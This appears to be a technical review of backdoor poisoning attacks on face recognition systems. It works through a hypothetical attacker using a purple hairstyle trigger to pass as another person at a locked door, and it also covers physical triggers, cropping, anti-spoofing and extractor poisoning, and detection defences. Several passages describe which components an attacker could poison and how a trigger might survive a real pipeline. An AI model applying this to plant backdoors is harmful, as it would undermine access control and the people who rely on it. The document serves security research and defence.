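The resulting image still has traces of editing, because the hair comes from the generator and the join may leave a seam. The method also works badly if Tina has long hair, which would stick out from under the hi-top. The opposite test, with the generated face and Tina's original hair, would help check the finding. If the network still classified the image as "Tom", the purple hair could hardly be the reason.

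An unpoisoned network should also be tested on all these pictures. If it no longer recognised Tina in the edited ones, the edit itself would have made her harder to recognise, regardless of the backdoor's effect.

Photographing volunteers in wigs is the most direct test because it involves no editing. A fair comparison would need photographs of each volunteer in a brown wig as well as a purple one, since any wig can cover part of the forehead and change the apparent shape of the head. The volunteers' ordinary photographs would also have to be in the training data under their own names. Otherwise the network could not identify them correctly even without a wig, and it would be easier for the trigger to change the network's output.

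### When synthetic triggers meet real objects

Experiments with other triggers show that a network trained on edited pictures can respond to real objects. Wenger and colleagues found this with pasted sunglasses and bandanas. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested it with generative editors, which are closer to HairCLIP, in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (2023). Their attack, called VSSC, uses a language model to suggest objects that would look natural in the pictures and an image editor to add one. A second model that can interpret images then rejects edits in which the object is missing or looks out of place.

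For faces, the triggers were green glasses and bandanas. The attacker poisoned 1% of about 500,000 training photographs and gave them false labels. The network turned faces into embeddings, and the researchers tested whether it would match a person with the trigger to the target. The digital tests used LFW, a separate collection of faces. Wang and colleagues also printed edited pictures, photographed the prints with a phone, and photographed participants wearing the real objects.

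| Trigger | ASR, edited pictures | ASR, photographed prints | ASR, real objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandana, added by a generative editor | 98.98% | 94.47% | 91.64% |
| Green glasses, added by a generative editor | 91.07% | 83.96% | 80.52% |
| Green glasses, pasted from a photograph | 91.30% | 59.17% | 63.31% |
| Checkerboard patch | 84.79% | 58.08% | 68.78% |

The pasted glasses were the same pair that the participants wore, but training on them prepared the network less well for the real pair than training on generated glasses did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the generative editor drawing the object a little differently in each picture, which teaches the network to tolerate variation. HairCLIP also draws the hair differently for each photograph, so this result is encouraging for someone planning to use BAAT with real hair.

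The percentages may overstate how well all the attacks worked, though. WaNet and an attack called SIG, which adds a wave pattern, had ASRs of about 49% on edited pictures and 48% on photographed prints. Printing lowered every other attack's score, and it should have damaged WaNet's slight warp too. A score near 50% might therefore mean that the backdoor isn't working at all. If so, the 80.52% for real glasses is less impressive than it looks, and the pasted glasses barely worked on real faces.

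Wang and colleagues found a larger gap between edited and real triggers when the task was to classify dogs and food. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a red flower had an ASR of 95.65% in edited pictures of dogs and 97.62% in photographed prints, but only 65% in photographs with real flowers. For nuts in pictures of food, the corresponding figures were 93.91%, 93.33% and 60%. There were only about 42 prints of dogs and 30 of food, but the results suggest that photographing the edited pictures had little effect on the ASR. Most of the drop came from replacing generated flowers and nuts with real ones.

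Photographing prints of edited hairstyles would therefore be a poor substitute for photographing real hair. It would test whether the trigger survives being photographed, but the print would still show HairCLIP's version of a hi-top, and perhaps some traces of the editing. Raising the poisoning rate to 30% increased the ASR with real flowers to 89%, so more varied examples may help. But BAAT already poisons 80% of Tom's photographs, which leaves little room to raise the rate.

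Yang, La and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Physical Backdoor Datasets*, developed the VSSC approach into a general method for researchers who can't photograph enough real triggers. They calculate that poisoning 5% of ImageNet would take 65,000 such photographs. Their software can edit existing pictures or generate new ones, and then keeps those that a scoring model rates as most natural. They report an "impressive attack success rate" on real photographs, and say that their synthetic datasets behave much like the real ones in earlier studies.

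Yang and colleagues prefer fairly common triggers, as does *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, so a purple hi-top would be too rare. They ask a model that can interpret images which objects would suit each picture, and favour those it suggests for 10% to 50% of the pictures in the dataset. More common objects would set off the backdoor too often.

These results make it plausible that a network could learn a real hairstyle from edited pictures. They are weaker evidence on whether BAAT would succeed, because the VSSC attacker uses false labels and can show the network many different people wearing the trigger. BAAT also needs a trigger learned on Tom's face to work on a new face, which these results hardly test.

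### Blur, compression and noise

A simpler way to imitate a camera is to damage the test pictures with software. *FIDA* tests its eyebrow trigger with blur, JPEG compression and two kinds of random noise, each applied separately. Without damage, the ASR was 99.62%, excluding pictures that already belonged to the target class.

Mild blur made little difference. Stronger blur weakened the backdoor before it removed the broader facial features the classifier needed for its ordinary task. JPEG compression also lowered the ASR sharply, while ordinary pictures remained comparatively easy to classify. The noise harmed benign accuracy more than the backdoor. Blur and compression remove small details, but scattered noise leaves the shape of an eyebrow mostly intact.

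A hairstyle should be less fragile than an eyebrow because it covers many more pixels. In *FIDA*'s small images, an eyebrow can be only a few pixels high. When Wang and colleagues blurred, compressed or added noise to pictures, their large, colourful trigger, a red flower, held up better overall than the triggers of eight other attacks. A purple hi-top might do as well if the network has learned its colour and general shape. If the network relies on the texture of the curls, or on fine traces left by the generator, compression should weaken the trigger much more. Running these tests on BAAT would therefore also help to show what its network has learned.

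The paper on *FIDA* concedes that such simulations "do not fully reproduce a physical environment". Real makeup and accessories look different depending on the lighting, angle and camera, and a real picture usually combines several kinds of damage. Blurring an edited photograph also can't show how real hair would differ from the edited hair.

### Why hair is harder to test than sunglasses

A haircut's appearance varies more from person to person than that of a pair of sunglasses. A hi-top that stands up by itself on someone with tight curls may need a lot of hairspray on someone with fine, straight hair. Purple dye looks different on black hair than on bleached hair, and it fades. A volunteer with a shaved head would have to wait months for enough hair to grow, and one with long hair would have to agree to have it cut.

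The hairdresser also has no clear model to copy, because "purple hi-top" covers many haircuts and HairCLIP draws a somewhat different one on each face. HairCLIP accepts a reference photograph instead of a description, so an attacker could avoid some of this uncertainty by getting the haircut first, photographing it, and transferring it to Tom's pictures. But Wei and colleagues note that their editor sometimes loses the fine structure of a reference hairstyle, so the match would still be imperfect.

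Wigs solve the problems of time and consent. A single wig would be as uniform as a pair of sunglasses, but success with it might only show that the network recognises that wig. Researchers would need to test several wigs in the same style, and preferably some real haircuts, to find out whether the hairstyle itself works as a trigger.

An attacker's task is easier than a researcher's in one respect. Tina only needs the trigger to work on herself, and she can practise with a network she has trained. A researcher who wants to know how often people like Tina would succeed has to test many of them.

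### How many people a test would need

Suppose that researchers photograph ten people with purple hi-tops, once each, and the network identifies eight of them as Tom. The observed ASR is 80%, the same as in the edited pictures, but the true rate could be quite different. If p is the true rate and the ten results are independent, the probability of exactly k successes is

C(10, k) p^k (1 − p)^(10 − k)

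where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of ten. The usual exact 95% interval leaves out values of p that make the observed result too surprising in either direction. At p = 0.44, the chance of eight or more successes is about 2.5%. At p = 0.97, the chance of eight or fewer is only a little higher than that. The interval therefore runs from roughly 44% to 97%, so the backdoor might fail more than half the time or hardly ever. With 80 successes among 100 people, it would shrink to about 71% to 87%.

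Taking more photographs of the same ten people helps much less. If Tina's face is easy to mistake for Tom's, the backdoor will tend to work in all her pictures, and if her hair doesn't resemble the edited hi-top, it will tend to fail in all of them. A common approximation for the number of independent results is

nm / [1 + (m − 1)r]

where n is the number of people, m is the number of photographs of each, and r is the correlation between results for the same person. Ten people with 20 photographs each give 200 pictures. If r is 0.5, these are worth about 19 independent results, and if r is 1, they are worth only ten. Treating all 200 as independent would give an interval of about 74% to 85% for an observed ASR of 80%, which would be far too narrow. The correlation could well be high, since Dao and colleagues' results for different pairs of people ranged from complete failure to almost complete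 success.

Small physical tests of other triggers have the same weakness. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports an ASR of 85.81% for a simulated physical trigger and 75% for real photographs. The difference of about 11 percentage points could be due to chance, because there were only 28 real photographs. Even if they were all independent, the confidence interval for the 75% figure would run from about 55% to 89%, which includes 85.81%. The photographs came from only seven scenes, which makes the result even less certain.

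A study of hair would also need to train more than one network. In Zhu and colleagues' digital tests, the ASR varied by more than 10 percentage points depending on which person was the target. If Tom were the only target, testing more volunteers in purple wigs would not reveal that variation.

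## What cropping, alignment and matching do to a hairstyle trigger

Suppose that Tina gets a real purple hi-top and that it sets off the backdoor in a classifier like the one Zhu and colleagues trained. To get through a locked door as Tom, she still has to get the hairstyle past the rest of a face recognition system. In the design that Le Roux and colleagues tested, each camera frame goes through five steps:

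1. A detector finds the face in a picture of 640 × 640 pixels and marks five points on it: the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth.
2. An alignment program turns and scales the picture until the eyes are in fixed positions, then crops it to a square.
3. An anti-spoofing network checks that the face belongs to a live person and not to a printed photograph or a screen.
4. An extractor turns a crop of 112 × 112 pixels into an embedding.
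5. A matcher compares this embedding with a stored one.

Zhu and colleagues report resizing every picture to 128 × 128 pixels but mention no face detector, alignment or tighter crop, so their classifier presumably received most of the hair that HairCLIP drew.

### How much hair the crop leaves

Face detection is unlikely to stop Tina. In the pipeline that Le Roux and colleagues report in most detail, an unpoisoned detector still found at least 94% of faces after software added a trigger to them. A long fringe might hide the eyes and disturb alignment, but a hi-top leaves the eyes clear.

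The crop is a bigger obstacle. Le Roux and colleagues put the eyes a third of the way down the square, at 30% and 70% of its width. ArcFace, a widely used method for training extractors, has its own standard template. Two code libraries on Docs.rs, *face_id 0.4.1* and *od_opencv 0.10.1*, list identical eye positions for it. An adult's eyes are typically about 6.3 cm apart, which gives a rough idea of how much of the head each crop includes:

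| | Le Roux and colleagues | ArcFace template |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the eyes | 45 pixels | 35 pixels |
| From the eyes to the top edge | 37 pixels | 52 pixels |
| The same height on an adult's head | about 5 cm | about 9 cm |
| Width of the whole crop | about 16 cm | about 20 cm |

The eyes are about halfway up the head, so the top of the skull is 11 or 12 cm above them. The narrower crop ends on the forehead and the ArcFace crop ends near the hairline, so neither includes hair that stands above the skull. The ArcFace crop might include some purple at the hairline and temples, so the colour is more likely to survive than the cut. A jewfro would do a little better than a hi-top, because the ArcFace crop leaves room for two or three centimetres of curls on each side of the head.

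The crop also affects training. If the victim aligns and crops the training photographs in the same way, Tom's 320 edited pictures lose their hi-tops before they reach the network, so it has little chance to learn the trigger. If the victim trains on uncropped photographs but crops the camera's pictures, the network may learn the trigger but will rarely receive it.

An attacker who knew about the crop would probably choose a fringe, a beard or eyebrows instead. Wenger and colleagues found that triggers on the face usually work better than triggers beside it, which also favours those features. But crops differ between systems, and a loose one could leave the whole hairstyle in the picture.

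### The anti-spoofing check

If Tina held up a phone showing an edited picture of herself, an anti-spoofing network should reject it as a fake. She could avoid the check only by submitting the image file directly. With a real haircut, she is a live person with unusual hair, and the network has no obvious reason to reject her.

An anti-spoofing network might still reject a live person with the trigger hairstyle. In Le Roux and colleagues' tests, an unpoisoned network accepted about 96% of ordinary live faces. (Their table labels this figure a rejection rate, but the other results make sense only if it is an acceptance rate.) The network accepted only about 20% of the same faces after software added a small patch or a patterned mask, and 79% after software added a faint wave pattern over the whole face. These digital changes may look fake in ways that dyed hair doesn't, so a real hi-top could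 lower acceptance much less.

The attacker could also poison the anti-spoofing check. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes a way to stop a network from detecting certain fakes by poisoning its training data, using a technique for disguising people's identities in photographs. Le Roux and colleagues trained anti-spoofing networks that accepted up to 100% of fake faces carrying a trigger. A printed picture of Tina with edited hair might get past such a network, but the extractor would still have to match it to Tom.

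### A name or a similarity score

Zhu and colleagues' closed-set classifier always outputs one of its 20 names, so in principle a probability just above 5% is enough for it to output "Tom", whereas a matcher can return no match at all.

The networks also differ in quality. Zhu and colleagues' classifiers identified about 80% of ordinary photographs correctly. One of Le Roux and colleagues' extractors, MobileFaceNet, was 99.6% accurate at judging whether two photographs showed the same person on LFW, a standard test with people who weren't in the training data. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since guessing would give 5% on the first task and 50% on the second. But an extractor trained on thousands of people, many of whom change their hair between photographs, probably relies on hair less than a classifier trained on 20.

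A small example shows what the trigger has to do to an embedding. If every embedding has length 1, the cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is

cos(a, b) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + …

Two embeddings at right angles have a similarity of 0. Three numbers per embedding are enough for the example:

- Tom's stored embedding is (1, 0, 0).
- Tina's ordinary embedding is (0.10, 0.995, 0).

Their similarity is 0.10, or an angle of about 84°. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used a threshold of 0.35 for six recognition models. With that threshold, two faces match if the angle between them is at most 69.5°, so the system rejects Tina's claim to be Tom.

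Suppose first that purple hair turns Tina's embedding directly towards Tom's. If the system compares her only with Tom, a turn of 15° is enough for her to pass as him, or 31° with a stricter threshold of 0.6. If the system searches a gallery that also includes Tina, 15° isn't enough, because her new embedding is still much closer to her own stored one than to Tom's. It has to turn more than half of the 84° between their stored embeddings before the system returns "Tom".

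The hair might instead push the embeddings of everyone who has it in a shared direction unrelated to Tom. Suppose this direction is h = (0, 0, 1) and the push is as large as the original embedding, e. Each person's new embedding is then (e + h)/√2.

| Tina with a hi-top, compared with | Similarity | Match at 0.35? |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's ordinary photograph | 0.07 | no |
| Tom with a hi-top | 0.55 | yes |
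| Tina's ordinary photograph | 0.71 | yes |

In this case the hairstyle can work against Tom only if he also enrolled with a hi-top. For a push of strength s, the similarity between the two hi-top photographs is (0.10 + s²)/(1 + s²), which reaches 0.35 at s = 0.62. The hair would need more than half as much influence on the embedding as the rest of the face.

### Poisoning an open-set recogniser

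Researchers disagree about whether ordinary data poisoning can produce such a shift. *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, by Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), planted backdoors with the usual closed-set methods and then used the poisoned networks for open-set recognition. The networks became so bad at recognising ordinary faces that probably nobody would deploy them.

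One of the triggers Voth and colleagues tested was a hat, which covers much the same area as a hairstyle. They set the threshold so that one in 1,000 pairs of different people would match by mistake. At that threshold, an ArcFace model trained to tell 100 people apart failed to match 41.0% of LFW pairs of photos of the same person. With the hat, it failed to link 26.4% of pictures to the target. When the training covered only five people, the two error rates were 97.9% and 72.8%, so in both cases the backdoor failed less often than ordinary matching.

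The small number of people may explain much of this. Training a network to separate 100 faces does little to produce embeddings that work for people it wasn't trained on, with or without poisoned data.

Voth and colleagues' alternative, Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss, changes the training objective. One part of the loss keeps the embeddings of ordinary faces normal, and the other produces the attacker's result when the trigger is present. This resembles the objective in *FIDA* and also requires control over training.

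Le Roux and colleagues found that poisoned data could be enough to plant a backdoor. They used a large training set and the standard losses for open-set recognition, and succeeded with all five kinds of extractor they tried. With false labels, two different people wearing the same trigger matched up to 100% of the time. Poisoning MobileFaceNet with a small patch lowered its accuracy on LFW only from 99.6% to 99.5%.

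Correct labels, which BAAT depends on, made the attack much weaker. On another extractor, GhostFaceNetV2, the match rates across seven test datasets were:

| Trigger | False labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 100% | 0.5–7.3% |
| Wave pattern over the face | 100% | 9.4–33.9% |

The wave worked better than the patch when the poisoned images kept their correct labels, which fits Zhu and colleagues' argument that a clean-label trigger has to be strong. But even the wave usually failed, and an aligned crop would leave much less of a hi-top than of a pattern that covers the face.

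These rates also assume that both people wear the trigger, as an accomplice would at enrolment. Le Roux and colleagues tried to remove the need for an accomplice by training a trigger to match many people who had enrolled normally, but its success rate never exceeded 15.2%. Matching many people is harder than matching Tom alone, especially if his photographs are in the training data, so the result doesn't rule out a hairstyle that impersonates only Tom.

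The size of the training set is another difficulty. MobileFaceNet learned a backdoor triggered by a small patch when 0.05% of the training pictures were poisoned and falsely labelled, but not when 0.01% were. Each training step used a batch of 1,024 pictures, so at 0.01% only about one batch in ten contained a poisoned picture. Le Roux and colleagues suspect that the network forgot the trigger between those batches. Zhu and colleagues' 320 edited photographs made up 4% of their small dataset, but would make up only 0.01% of a dataset of 3.2 million.

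### Which attacks survived the whole system

Le Roux and colleagues combined two detectors, two anti-spoofing networks and five extractors into 20 pipelines, and tested 15 attack scenarios. In each test, they attacked only one component. They found that an attacker could put a backdoor in any of the three networks:

- A poisoned detector can find a face where there is only a pattern, or mark the points on a real face as if it were rotated by 30°.
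- A poisoned anti-spoofing network accepts fakes that carry the trigger.
- A poisoned extractor gives similar embeddings to different people who wear the trigger.

They measured an attack's overall success by its survival rate, which is the share of faces that the detector found, multiplied by the share of those that passed the anti-spoofing check and the share of the remaining pairs that matched. For a small patch and an extractor poisoned with false labels, the survival rate was 0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978, or 19.8%. This attack worked almost perfectly on the extractor alone but failed about four times out of five in the full system.

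The table gives results for one of the 20 pipelines. All of these triggers were digital.

| Poisoned network | Trigger | Passed anti-spoofing | Matched | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, rotated points | wave | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Detector, false face | wave | 72.7% | 98.8% | 71.8% |
| Anti-spoofing | wave | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Anti-spoofing | glasses | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
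| Anti-spoofing | optimised patch | 7.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Extractor, false labels | small patch | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Extractor, correct labels | small patch | 20.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Extractor, correct labels | wave | 79.4% | 92.2% | 69.0% |

The optimised patch had fooled the anti-spoofing network every time when Le Roux and colleagues tested the network alone. They suggest that alignment damaged the pattern. Unlike the patch, a hairstyle doesn't depend on exact pixel values. But Zhu and colleagues' attack succeeded less than half as often when a defence shrank the pictures by 9%, so a hairstyle trigger may still be sensitive to changes of scale.

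The most successful attack was on the detector. A hairstyle would also be most likely to work as a trigger there, because the detector runs before the crop and its input includes the entire hi-top. A detector that misplaced the eyes whenever the image contained purple hair could misalign the face of anyone with that hairstyle, and two badly aligned faces may match each other. Nobody seems to have tried this with hair.

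Some of the high match rates have little to do with poisoning. In the anti-spoofing rows, an unpoisoned extractor matched 89.6% of pairs of different people when both faces had the wave pattern. Poisoning the extractor with correctly labelled pictures raised this only to 92.2%, on a different set of photographs. Poisoning with false labels had a much larger effect for the small patch, raising the rate from 2.9% to 97.8%. A test of hairstyles would also need an unpoisoned extractor as a control, because it too might match different people more often when they have identical purple hair.

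Le Roux and colleagues also tried a physical trigger, a beige sticky note that people held in one hand. They poisoned an extractor using 20 photographs of the note, then photographed ten people nine times over two days. The survival rate was about 70% when both pictures in a pair came from the same day and about 20% when they came from different days. Le Roux and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in conditions such as the lighting. The trigger also failed if fingers covered two or more of the note's edges. An accomplice would normally enrol well before the attack, so the lower figure is more realistic. Hair would also grow and fade between the two dates.

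For extractors, Le Roux and colleagues recommend training on many people and limiting the number of photographs of each, which keeps any one person's share of the data small. They also propose a defence called Early Identity Pruning. Every 500 batches, it removes the person whom the network has learned fastest, until ten people are gone. The poisoned identity was reliably among them, and the attack success rate was zero after 3,000 batches. This might also catch a BAAT target, since bright purple hair should make Tom easy to learn, but the tests didn't include a hairstyle. For anti-spoofing networks, they recommend existing defences for classifiers. Open-set systems have fewer options, and Unnervik (2024) notes that research on detecting backdoors has largely ignored them.

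Some systems add a check of picture quality, which gave limited protection. Between 70% and 90% of the faces with digital triggers passed it.

### Enrolling one photograph instead

An attacker can also succeed without poisoning the training data. In FIBA (unrelated to *FIDA*), an attack by Chen, Shen and colleagues, an accomplice again enrols with a trigger, this time a printed patch over part of the face. The attack works because the patch replaces the features that an unpoisoned extractor uses to tell people apart.

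The physical tests were more extensive than most tests of backdoors. Five volunteers enrolled with patches and five others tried to pass as them, which gave 25 pairs. With photographs of real wearers at both stages, the number of successful pairs on five commercial services was:

| Service | Successful pairs out of 25 |
|---|---|
| ArcSoft | 24 |
| Face++ | 24 |
| Alibaba | 14 |
| Tencent | 8 |
| Huawei | 2 |

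On ArcSoft, the attack success rate stayed above 95% in very dim and very bright light, and above 85% when the camera angle varied by up to 20° to either side. Chen, Shen and colleagues also tested three face recognition devices that check for a live person. With up to three attempts to adjust the patch, the attack worked for 5, 13 and 25 of the 25 pairs on the three devices. When the attackers also wore an ordinary face mask, which hid more of their own features, it worked for all 25 pairs on every device.

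A hi-top leaves the face uncovered, so it couldn't easily replace the patch. In digital tests, a patch worked best around the eyes and worst in the background around the face.

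## Telling a planted trigger from an ordinary correlation

Suppose someone tests a face recogniser on volunteers in purple wigs, and it identifies most of them as Tom. An attacker could have planted this link, or Tom may simply have purple hair in most of his photographs.

Training has the same effect whether or not someone planted the correlation. If most of Tom's photographs come from one film for which he shaved his head, and few other people in the dataset have shaved heads, the network can lower its loss by linking shaved heads to Tom, even though nobody planned this.

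Dao and colleagues ran into an ordinary correlation that resembled a planted trigger in the earlier version of their study. For one pair of people, the attack success rate (ASR) was 26.21% (15.51% on VGG-16) before the researchers added any trigger images to the training set. The target mostly wore black glasses in ordinary photographs. Filtering out 34 images cut the ASR from 61.54% to 5.98%, so most of the attack's apparent success seems to have depended on the target's own glasses.

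### Why no general test can exist

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) uses two kinds of example to argue that nobody can tell a backdoor trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack.

An attacker can plant a trigger that looks natural. In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when a picture from another class contained a hat. A cat in a hat is unusual, but the label is right and such pictures do exist, so it isn't obvious that a detector should flag them.

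In the second, nobody plants anything. Models trained on the original ImageNet tend to label a picture of something else "tennis ball" when someone adds a tennis ball to it. Khaddaj and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that deer antlers have a similar effect on models trained on CIFAR-10.

We can make the argument exact for hair. Suppose that Tom is an accomplice who dyes his hair purple, takes 320 genuine photographs of himself and submits them under his real name. Now suppose instead that Tom just likes purple hair and submits the same 320 photographs. The two training sets are identical, so for any test that looks only at the data and the model,

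P(alarm | Tom is an accomplice) = P(alarm | Tom is innocent)

A test that flags 90% of such accomplices therefore also flags 90% of such innocent people. The accomplice's plan might not work, though. When Dao and colleagues tried something similar with sunglasses on ResNet-50, it failed for four out of five pairs of people.

BAAT should be easier to confirm because its pictures are edited with HairCLIP, which may leave traces. An investigator could also compare Tom's files with the original copies in VGGFace2, or ask Tom whether he ever had purple hair. Testing how the network responds to purple hair can't replace this evidence about where the pictures came from.

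Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume, and describe how each assumption can fail. None of the four fits a purple hi-top well:

| Assumption | How it can fail | With a purple hi-top |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean pictures form separate groups in the network's internal representation | the attacker designs the attack to avoid this | genuine pictures of Tom with purple hair could form a separate group too |
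| The trigger is small or has a particular shape | the attacker uses something like a hat | the edit changes much of the picture |
| Poisoned pictures don't help the model with clean ones | the labels are correct | edited pictures still show Tom's face, so they can help |
| Features found in more pictures than the attacker can alter are enough for good accuracy | many useful features are rare | only 80 of Tom's pictures are unaltered, against 320 altered ones |

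Natural backdoors are also common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found 315 of them in 56 ordinary models downloaded from the internet. Scanners designed for planted backdoors detected at most 65. Tao and colleagues consider natural backdoors as dangerous as planted ones, because an attacker can exploit either. Someone who only wants a secure door might therefore not care how the link arose, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust the data supplier.

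Even a reliable scanner could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that one face dataset in 100 contains a planted hairstyle trigger, and that one honest dataset in ten happens to link some hairstyle to one person. Among 1,000 datasets, a scanner that finds every such link would flag 10 poisoned datasets and 99 honest ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would point to an attack.

### The strongest feature in the data

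Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure strength by how much one more example changes the model. For a given feature, let g(k) be the model's average output on pictures with the feature when exactly k training pictures have it. The output here is a margin, roughly how far the score for the picture's label is ahead of the other scores. The feature's strength is

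s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If p training pictures contain the trigger, the assumption is that

s_trigger(αp) ≥ δ + s_other(αp)

for every other feature that also occurs in p pictures. Here δ is a positive number and α is a fraction, usually one half in their experiments, because they trained each model on a random half of the data.

The case for this assumption starts from what a successful attack requires. Without poisoned pictures, the model should rarely give triggered pictures the attacker's label, so g(0) is small. With all of them, it should usually do so, so g(p) is large, and g must rise steeply somewhere in between. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to deal with the attacker's choice first.

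Khaddaj and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 in eight experiments, half of them with correct labels. For each experiment, they trained 100,000 models and estimated how much each training picture affects the output for every other. They then searched for groups of pictures that strongly support one another and removed the 10% of the training set with the highest scores (20% in one experiment). Accuracy on triggered pictures was as low as 10.67% without the defence and at least 83% in every experiment with it. The defence lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

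None of this involved faces, and there are several reasons to doubt that purple hair would be the strongest feature in BAAT's dataset. One is that people's faces are strong features too. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 varied pictures in each class, so few other features are as strong as a red square in 750 of them. BAAT's dataset has 400 pictures of each person, and purple hair appears in 320 pictures. "Jane facing the camera" might also describe about 320, and a network trained on few pictures of Jane could gain as much from one more as from one more picture of Tom's purple hair.

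Correct labels also weaken the argument that g(0) is small. The training pictures with purple hair all show Tom. Even if a random half of the dataset contained none of them, it would still include about 40 ordinary photographs of him, and the network could partly learn his face from those. This wasn't a serious problem on CIFAR-10, where the assumption held well in all four experiments with correct labels.

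The method can also fail when there are too many poisoned pictures. In one experiment with false labels and 5% poisoning, the models had already learned the trigger from half of the poisoned pictures, so adding another made no difference and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The method could barely tell poisoned pictures from clean ones until the researchers trained on random 30% subsets instead. Even if g must rise steeply somewhere, it may not do so at αp. BAAT poisons 4% of its dataset, but its ASR was still increasing with the poisoning rate, which suggests that the network had more to learn.

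Even if the assumption held for purple hair, the procedure couldn't distinguish the accomplice from the innocent Tom, because their photographs have the same effect on training. It also removes its 10% whether or not anyone has attacked the dataset. The procedure can be used to clean data, though it takes a lot of computation (100,000 models per dataset), but it can't confirm an attack.

### Triggers found in existing photographs

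*Natural Backdoor Datasets*, by several of the researchers who photographed volunteers in bandanas and sunglasses, shows how much material for triggers ordinary photographs contain. The method starts from the network of co-occurring objects described earlier, weighting each link by the number of pictures that contain both objects:

1. Four standard measures of centrality rank the objects. In Open Images, a large collection whose labels list everything in each picture, jeans are one of the candidates.
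2. The program takes the objects that often appear with jeans, such as guitars, motorcycles and skateboards, and drops weak links of fewer than 15 pictures.
3. From these it picks a large set of objects that rarely appear together. If guitars and motorcycles often shared a picture, the model could confuse them with each other or with the trigger.
4. The researchers keep sets with at least five classes, each with 200 pictures without the trigger and 50 with it.
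5. They give the pictures that contain jeans a false label. The trained model should then give that label to a guitar whenever there are jeans in the picture.

On Open Images, averaged over three triggers, the results were:

| Training data | Benign accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No false labels | 79% | 0% |
| False labels, without step 3 | 58% | 63% |
| False labels, all steps | 72% | 68% |

An ASR of 68% is moderate for an attack that poisons a fifth of the training data, and the seven-point drop in benign accuracy might attract attention. The baseline of 0% shows that jeans had no such effect until someone changed the labels. It is also surprisingly low, because a model that gets 21% of ordinary pictures wrong should choose each of the nine wrong labels about 2% of the time.

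So two objects can appear together often without creating a backdoor. The trigger also has to predict one label, as the false labels made it do here and as a shaved head does if only Tom has one. This attack leaves different evidence from BAAT because it pairs genuine pictures with false labels, while BAAT pairs fake pictures with correct labels. In a natural correlation, the pictures and labels are both genuine, as they are in the accomplice's case.

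The researchers suggest also using their method to look for misleading correlations. For faces, one could represent each person and each hairstyle as a point and look for hairstyles strongly linked to only one person. The search would find the link between Tom and purple hair whether or not it was planted, and a human could then investigate where it came from.

### What to compare an attack success rate with

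If a clean model would also mistake someone for the target, that match shouldn't count as a success for the attack. *FIDA* uses a clean encoder as a control in a face-retrieval test on 1% of the people in VGGFace2. In this test, an encoder ranks a gallery of photographs by similarity to a query photograph. The attack succeeds if the top results include someone from the attacker's chosen target group.

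| Encoder, given triggered photographs | Target group ranked first | Target group in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 11.67% | 48.67% |
| Backdoored | 55.83% | 93.50% |

Without the control, 93.50% would look like an almost perfect attack. But the clean encoder already returned the target group in the top five for nearly half of the queries. Most of that comes from having five chances. If each result had an independent 11.67% chance of showing the target group, at least one of the five would do so with probability

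1 − (1 − 0.1167)^5 = 46%

To see what the backdoor added, write a for the measured ASR and b for the clean model's rate. If the backdoor never undoes a success that the clean model would have had anyway, it changed the result in a share

(a − b) / (1 − b)

of the remaining cases. This gives 87% for the top five and 50% for first place. The backdoor clearly works, but someone who needs to be the first match would fail almost half the time. *FIDA* doesn't report how often the clean encoder returns the target group for photographs without the trigger. We therefore can't tell whether the drawn feature itself made faces look more like the target group's to a clean encoder, or whether that group was just common in the gallery.

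The same formula shows how much Zhu and colleagues' missing baseline could matter. If a clean model already sent 5% of the edited pictures to Tom, an ASR of 80% would mean that the backdoor redirected 79% of the rest to him. If the baseline were 26%, as for Dao and colleagues' sunglasses, the backdoor would have redirected 73% of the rest.

Researchers can run this control because they know which pictures they poisoned. An investigator with a suspicious model usually has no clean copy to compare it with. They could remove Tom's purple-haired photographs and train again, much as Dao and colleagues filtered out their 34 images. If the link disappeared, those photographs would be the cause, but the link would also disappear if Tom had dyed his own hair and nobody had planted the photographs.

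### Accidental activation

In the earlier version of their study, Dao and colleagues collected 8,104 extra images to test for accidental activation by a different object or a different person. They measured a "suspicion rate" as well as a false positive rate. They warn that attacks meant to work for anyone who wears the trigger raise suspicion. BAAT's attack is of this kind, while theirs are meant for one person. The main text of the 2026 version reports higher attack success rates but no test of accidental activation, so it doesn't show how many unintended people those stronger backdoors would let in.

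How often a hairstyle would cause accidents depends mainly on how many people have it. If N people visit a building each day, a share q of them have the hairstyle, and the backdoor works with probability a, the expected number of accidental activations per day is

N × q × a

Suppose a system handles 20,000 visits a day, one visitor in 2,000 has the hairstyle, and the ASR is 80%. Ten visitors a day would then have the hairstyle, and the system would identify eight of them as Tom. An attacker who came once that day would account for about one activation in nine.

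| Visitors with the hairstyle | Accidental activations |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 800 a day |
| 1 in 2,000 | 8 a day |
| 1 in 200,000 | about 1 every 12 days |

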